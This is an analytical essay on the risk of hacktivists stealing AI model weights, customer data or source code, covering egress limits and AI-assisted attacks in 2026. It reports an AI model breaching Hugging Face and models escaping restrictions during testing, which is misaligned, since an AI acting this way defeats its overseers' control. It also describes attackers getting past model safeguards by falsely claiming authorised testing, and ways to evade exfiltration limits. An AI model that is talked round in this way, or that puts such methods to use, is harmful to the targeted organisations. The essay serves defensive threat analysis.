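A thief could copy a model's weights overnight at a gigabit per second, but would have to stay hidden for three months at a megabit per second. Anthropic therefore limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. It hopes eventually to set the limits so low that a thief would struggle to copy a model before being detected, even after taking over much of the network. Unusual traffic would also trigger an alarm.

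Strict limits on outbound data are practical because a chatbot's answers are tiny compared with the model's weights. A cluster that produces 10,000 tokens a second sends out only about 40 kilobytes of text in that time. Images and video need far more, and engineers sometimes have to move weights between data centres, so a company can't apply the same limit everywhere.

A thief could cut the 93 days to 46 by storing each parameter in half a byte, usually with some loss of quality. If the limit applied to each connection separately, someone with ten connections could finish in just over nine days, so the company needs to limit the total speed across all connections. An insider might avoid the network and carry the weights out on a drive. In 2025, Anthropic described its limits as preliminary and did not publish the speed it allows.

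### What hacktivists have stolen and what they only claimed

In July 2023, a month after its attacks on Outlook, Anonymous Sudan claimed to have broken into Microsoft and taken the details of more than 30 million customer accounts. The group offered the data for $50,000. Microsoft denied the claim, saying that the sample was a collection of existing data and that it had seen no evidence of a breach. Companies have a reason to deny thefts, but later court records support Microsoft, since they contain little evidence of any break-ins by the group.

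Handala's attack on Stryker, an American medical technology company, in March 2026 is a much more serious precedent. The attack was destructive, and an attacker who can damage systems inside a company has usually gained the kind of access needed to steal data. But if Handala is a cover for Iranian intelligence, the attack is evidence of what a state team can do under a hacktivist name, and an AI company can learn little from it about volunteers with a Telegram channel.

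Prosecutors say Russian military intelligence backed Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, which allegedly went beyond DDoS attacks and tampered with water systems. Kramer had no such backing, but he started as a thief and never depended on DDoS attacks. None of these cases shows an independent DDoS group learning to break into a well-defended company.

### Breaches at AI companies

The best-known leaks of model weights required no hacking. RAND noted in 2024 that at least one leading model, and possibly a second, had permanently leaked. In March 2023, Meta's LLaMA appeared online after the company had given copies to approved researchers. In January 2024, the French company Mistral said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked one of its models. In both cases the developer had already given outsiders the weights, so the leaker only had to upload a file.

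The New York Times reported in 2024 that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from employees' discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. OpenAI's executives believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. If they were right, one person could steal know-how from a leading AI company at that time, though not necessarily its weights.

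Axios attributes the 2026 break-in at Hugging Face to an unreleased OpenAI model rather than a human intruder, and mentions other incidents in which AI companies' models escaped their restrictions during testing. An AI system can therefore breach an AI company, but hacktivists had no access to the OpenAI model.

A criminal campaign the same year came closer to testing the whole industry. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a Russian-speaking, financially motivated attacker who had previously targeted hotel booking sites. The attacker tricked an AI supplier's automated testing system into revealing its API keys, then tried similar methods on about 30 AI companies in four days. The attacker wanted to use a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, and tried more than a dozen routes to it, all of which failed. Anthropic was reporting on its own defences,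 but it is plausible that they held when the supplier's did not, because a small supplier is usually easier to break into than the company it serves.

### Reasons to expect only disruption

One reason to doubt that hacktivists could steal data or model weights is that DDoS attacks require different skills. Running them teaches someone to find slow pages and rent servers, but little about entering a private network, understanding it and staying hidden there. Anonymous Sudan disrupted major companies, but the court records don't show that it learned to break into them.

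Theft also brings less publicity than disruption while it is under way. A group stealing weights must keep quiet for weeks or months, since any boast would warn the company. Few hacktivists have shown such patience. Most of those who defaced Israeli sites in 2023 had stopped within three weeks, while copying a terabyte at one megabit per second takes about three months.

Hacktivists have easier ways to get what they want than stealing data or model weights. They can falsely claim a theft without breaking into anything, and the claim may get some of the same news coverage. Those who want to use a powerful model can steal an API key or download a capable model that a Chinese company has published openly. They have no practical need for the weights of Claude or ChatGPT unless they want to remove the model's safeguards or embarrass the company.

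### Reasons to expect theft

One argument that hacktivists could steal data or model weights is that they may already work at the company. An employee who objects to an AI company's military contracts, or believes that everyone should have its models, could become a hacktivist without any hacking skills. That person already has some access to the company's systems and may know where the weights are. RAND's experts disagreed about many methods of attack, but generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk.

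Outsiders can buy some of the capabilities they lack. Anonymous Sudan's customers rented attacks they could not have built, and there is a similar market for break-ins. Anthropic describes criminals who collect stolen passwords and login tokens in bulk, check which ones work and grade them by resale value. A hacktivist could buy an employee's login from such a seller, but it would provide only a foothold. An API key would not provide even that, because it lets a customer use a model without giving access to the machines that run it.

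A government can lend a hacktivist persona its own hackers, or steal the weights itself and let the persona publish them. Anthropic's 2025 promise does not cover such a state attack, even if the public sees only a hacktivist's name and logo.

Most volunteers lose interest within a fortnight, but supporters of this view can reply that one capable person who keeps going is enough, and that AI agents can do much of the tedious work. Publishing the weights of a famous model would also bring far more attention than an outage, and the company could not undo the release.

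Most of the sceptics' evidence comes from ordinary hacktivists, and it gives good reason to expect more traffic floods than thefts. The opposing case requires only one exceptional attacker, but nobody has publicly documented such an attacker taking weights from a leading AI company, and this is the case's weakest point. AI assistance for attackers is the part of the argument with the most new evidence.

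### What AI tools changed in 2026

Anthropic found that a single French-speaking hacktivist used Claude in the spring of 2026 to attack European political parties, news outlets, think tanks and their software suppliers. The attacker ran the campaign for a month on API keys stolen from Anthropic's customers, so the traffic was mixed with the customers' own. The attacker broke into at least 14 of the 42 organisations on their target list.

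AI agents helped with almost every stage, including searching for weaknesses and reviewing code. With Claude's help, the attacker wrote a program to exploit an undocumented flaw in WordPress, a popular system for running websites, and used it successfully on at least four sites. The attacker took about 140,000 records from one campaign platform, including some that contained people's political opinions. The attacker also built a search engine on the dark web where anyone could look up people connected with the targeted political movement.

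Anthropic concluded that AI is closing the gap between "low-level" hacktivists and advanced attackers, and that an attack's sophistication is no longer good evidence of who is behind it. This would make attacks harder to attribute, since investigators have often treated unusual skill as a sign of government involvement.

The case is strong evidence that one person can now do a lot of damage, but weaker evidence of how much AI contributed. Anthropic doesn't know what the attacker could have done without AI, and the attacker, who designed custom scanning tools, may not have been a beginner. A political party's website is also usually much easier to enter than an AI company's internal network. The attacker took an estimated 12 to 26 gigabytes in all, which is between 1% and 3% of the size of a one-terabyte model.

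CrowdStrike found a similar pattern among four hacking groups active between May and August. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a report by WIRED, says the groups often got past the models' safeguards by claiming to be doing authorised security testing. One group broke into at least 15 organisations in Argentina's health sector. The least skilled of the four, which worked in Indonesian, used publicly available tools and still got into several government sites in Indonesia and one in Bangladesh.

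None of the groups used new exploits, according to CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers. They used common, preventable weaknesses, and people still did some of the early probing before handing the work to AI. CrowdStrike could study these groups because all four had left their own servers open to the public, so more careful groups may be more capable than these four. The summary describes the Russian-speaking group as apparently financially motivated and does not identify any of the four as hacktivists.

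More than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud business, warned in an open letter on 27 August that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks. beSpacific's *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reproduces Axios' account, in which the companies argue that AI is making advanced hacking cheaper and easier to obtain. The signatories can see attacks that the public can't, but many of them sell AI or security products. Their letter is a forecast, and is weaker evidence than the documented break-ins.

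The American Bar Association's website went down on 24 November and was still offline ten days later. The association blamed "a high volume of AI-powered malicious activity" (Smalley, 2026, *American Bar Association*), which could describe automated break-in attempts, a flood of requests or several things at once. It named no attacker or motive, and its spokesperson declined to say whether anyone had taken sensitive information. The public facts don't establish whether there was a theft, and nothing in them connects the disruption to hacktivists.

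These cases suggest that AI lets some attackers do what RAND's scale would expect from a higher tier. One person with tier 2 resources (a few stolen keys and several weeks) broke into 14 organisations, which might once have taken a tier 3 team. If this is becoming common, companies that prepared for lone professionals need stronger protection against them. Attackers could also become more capable, because they mostly used older models. Anthropic found no hacking with its most powerful class of models, which have stricter safeguards.

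There is still little evidence that AI lets a hacktivist defeat the defences around model weights. The criminal who attacked 30 AI companies had AI agents and still failed to reach even a working copy of the unreleased Claude model. Defenders can use the same tools to find their own weaknesses before attackers do, though a company with a large security team will benefit sooner than a political party or a small supplier.

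### Customer data, source code and model weights

Customer data is the most likely target. Companies often share it with suppliers that handle payments, support or analytics, and a thief needs to break into only one of them. Anthropic describes a criminal who breached one software company and used that access to take data from roughly 200 of its customers. People also tell chatbots about their health, work and relationships, so a hacktivist could leak conversations to embarrass an AI company or expose its users.

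Limits on outbound traffic do little to prevent the theft of user conversations. A million conversations of ten kilobytes each add up to ten gigabytes, which would take 80 seconds to copy at a gigabit per second and less than a day at a megabit per second. The conversations may also be stored on systems that the limits protecting the weights don't cover. A company can reduce the damage by deleting old conversations and giving suppliers less data.

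Source code and research know-how are harder to reach than a supplier's customer list, but more people need access to them than to the weights. RAND notes that a model's architecture, the design its weights fit into, is small enough for an engineer to remember. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* adds that someone can give away some ideas in a short conversation or by letting another person see a screen. Microsoft lost source code in 2022 to Lapsus$, an extortion group that got in through a single employee account with limited access. A capable hacktivist could plausibly do the same to an AI company, and the intruder who breached OpenAI in 2023 obtained some information of this kind.

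Model weights are the least likely of the three to be stolen by an independent hacktivist. They are large, few people need direct access to them, and the leading companies have added special protections for them. The most plausible sources of a leak are an employee with access, a partner who already holds a copy, or a government that uses a hacktivist persona to publish what its own agents stole. AI tools may help an outsider with the early stages of an attack, but they don't remove the need for a second person's approval or speed up a slow connection.

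Much of a model's behaviour can be copied without breaking in, through distillation, which means asking the model many questions through its public interface and training another model on the answers. Anthropic has accused Chinese AI companies, including Moonshot and DeepSeek, of copying its models, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* (2026). Distillation is useful to a competitor but much less useful to a hacktivist, who would have to pay for the training and could then publish only an imitation, not the company's own weights.
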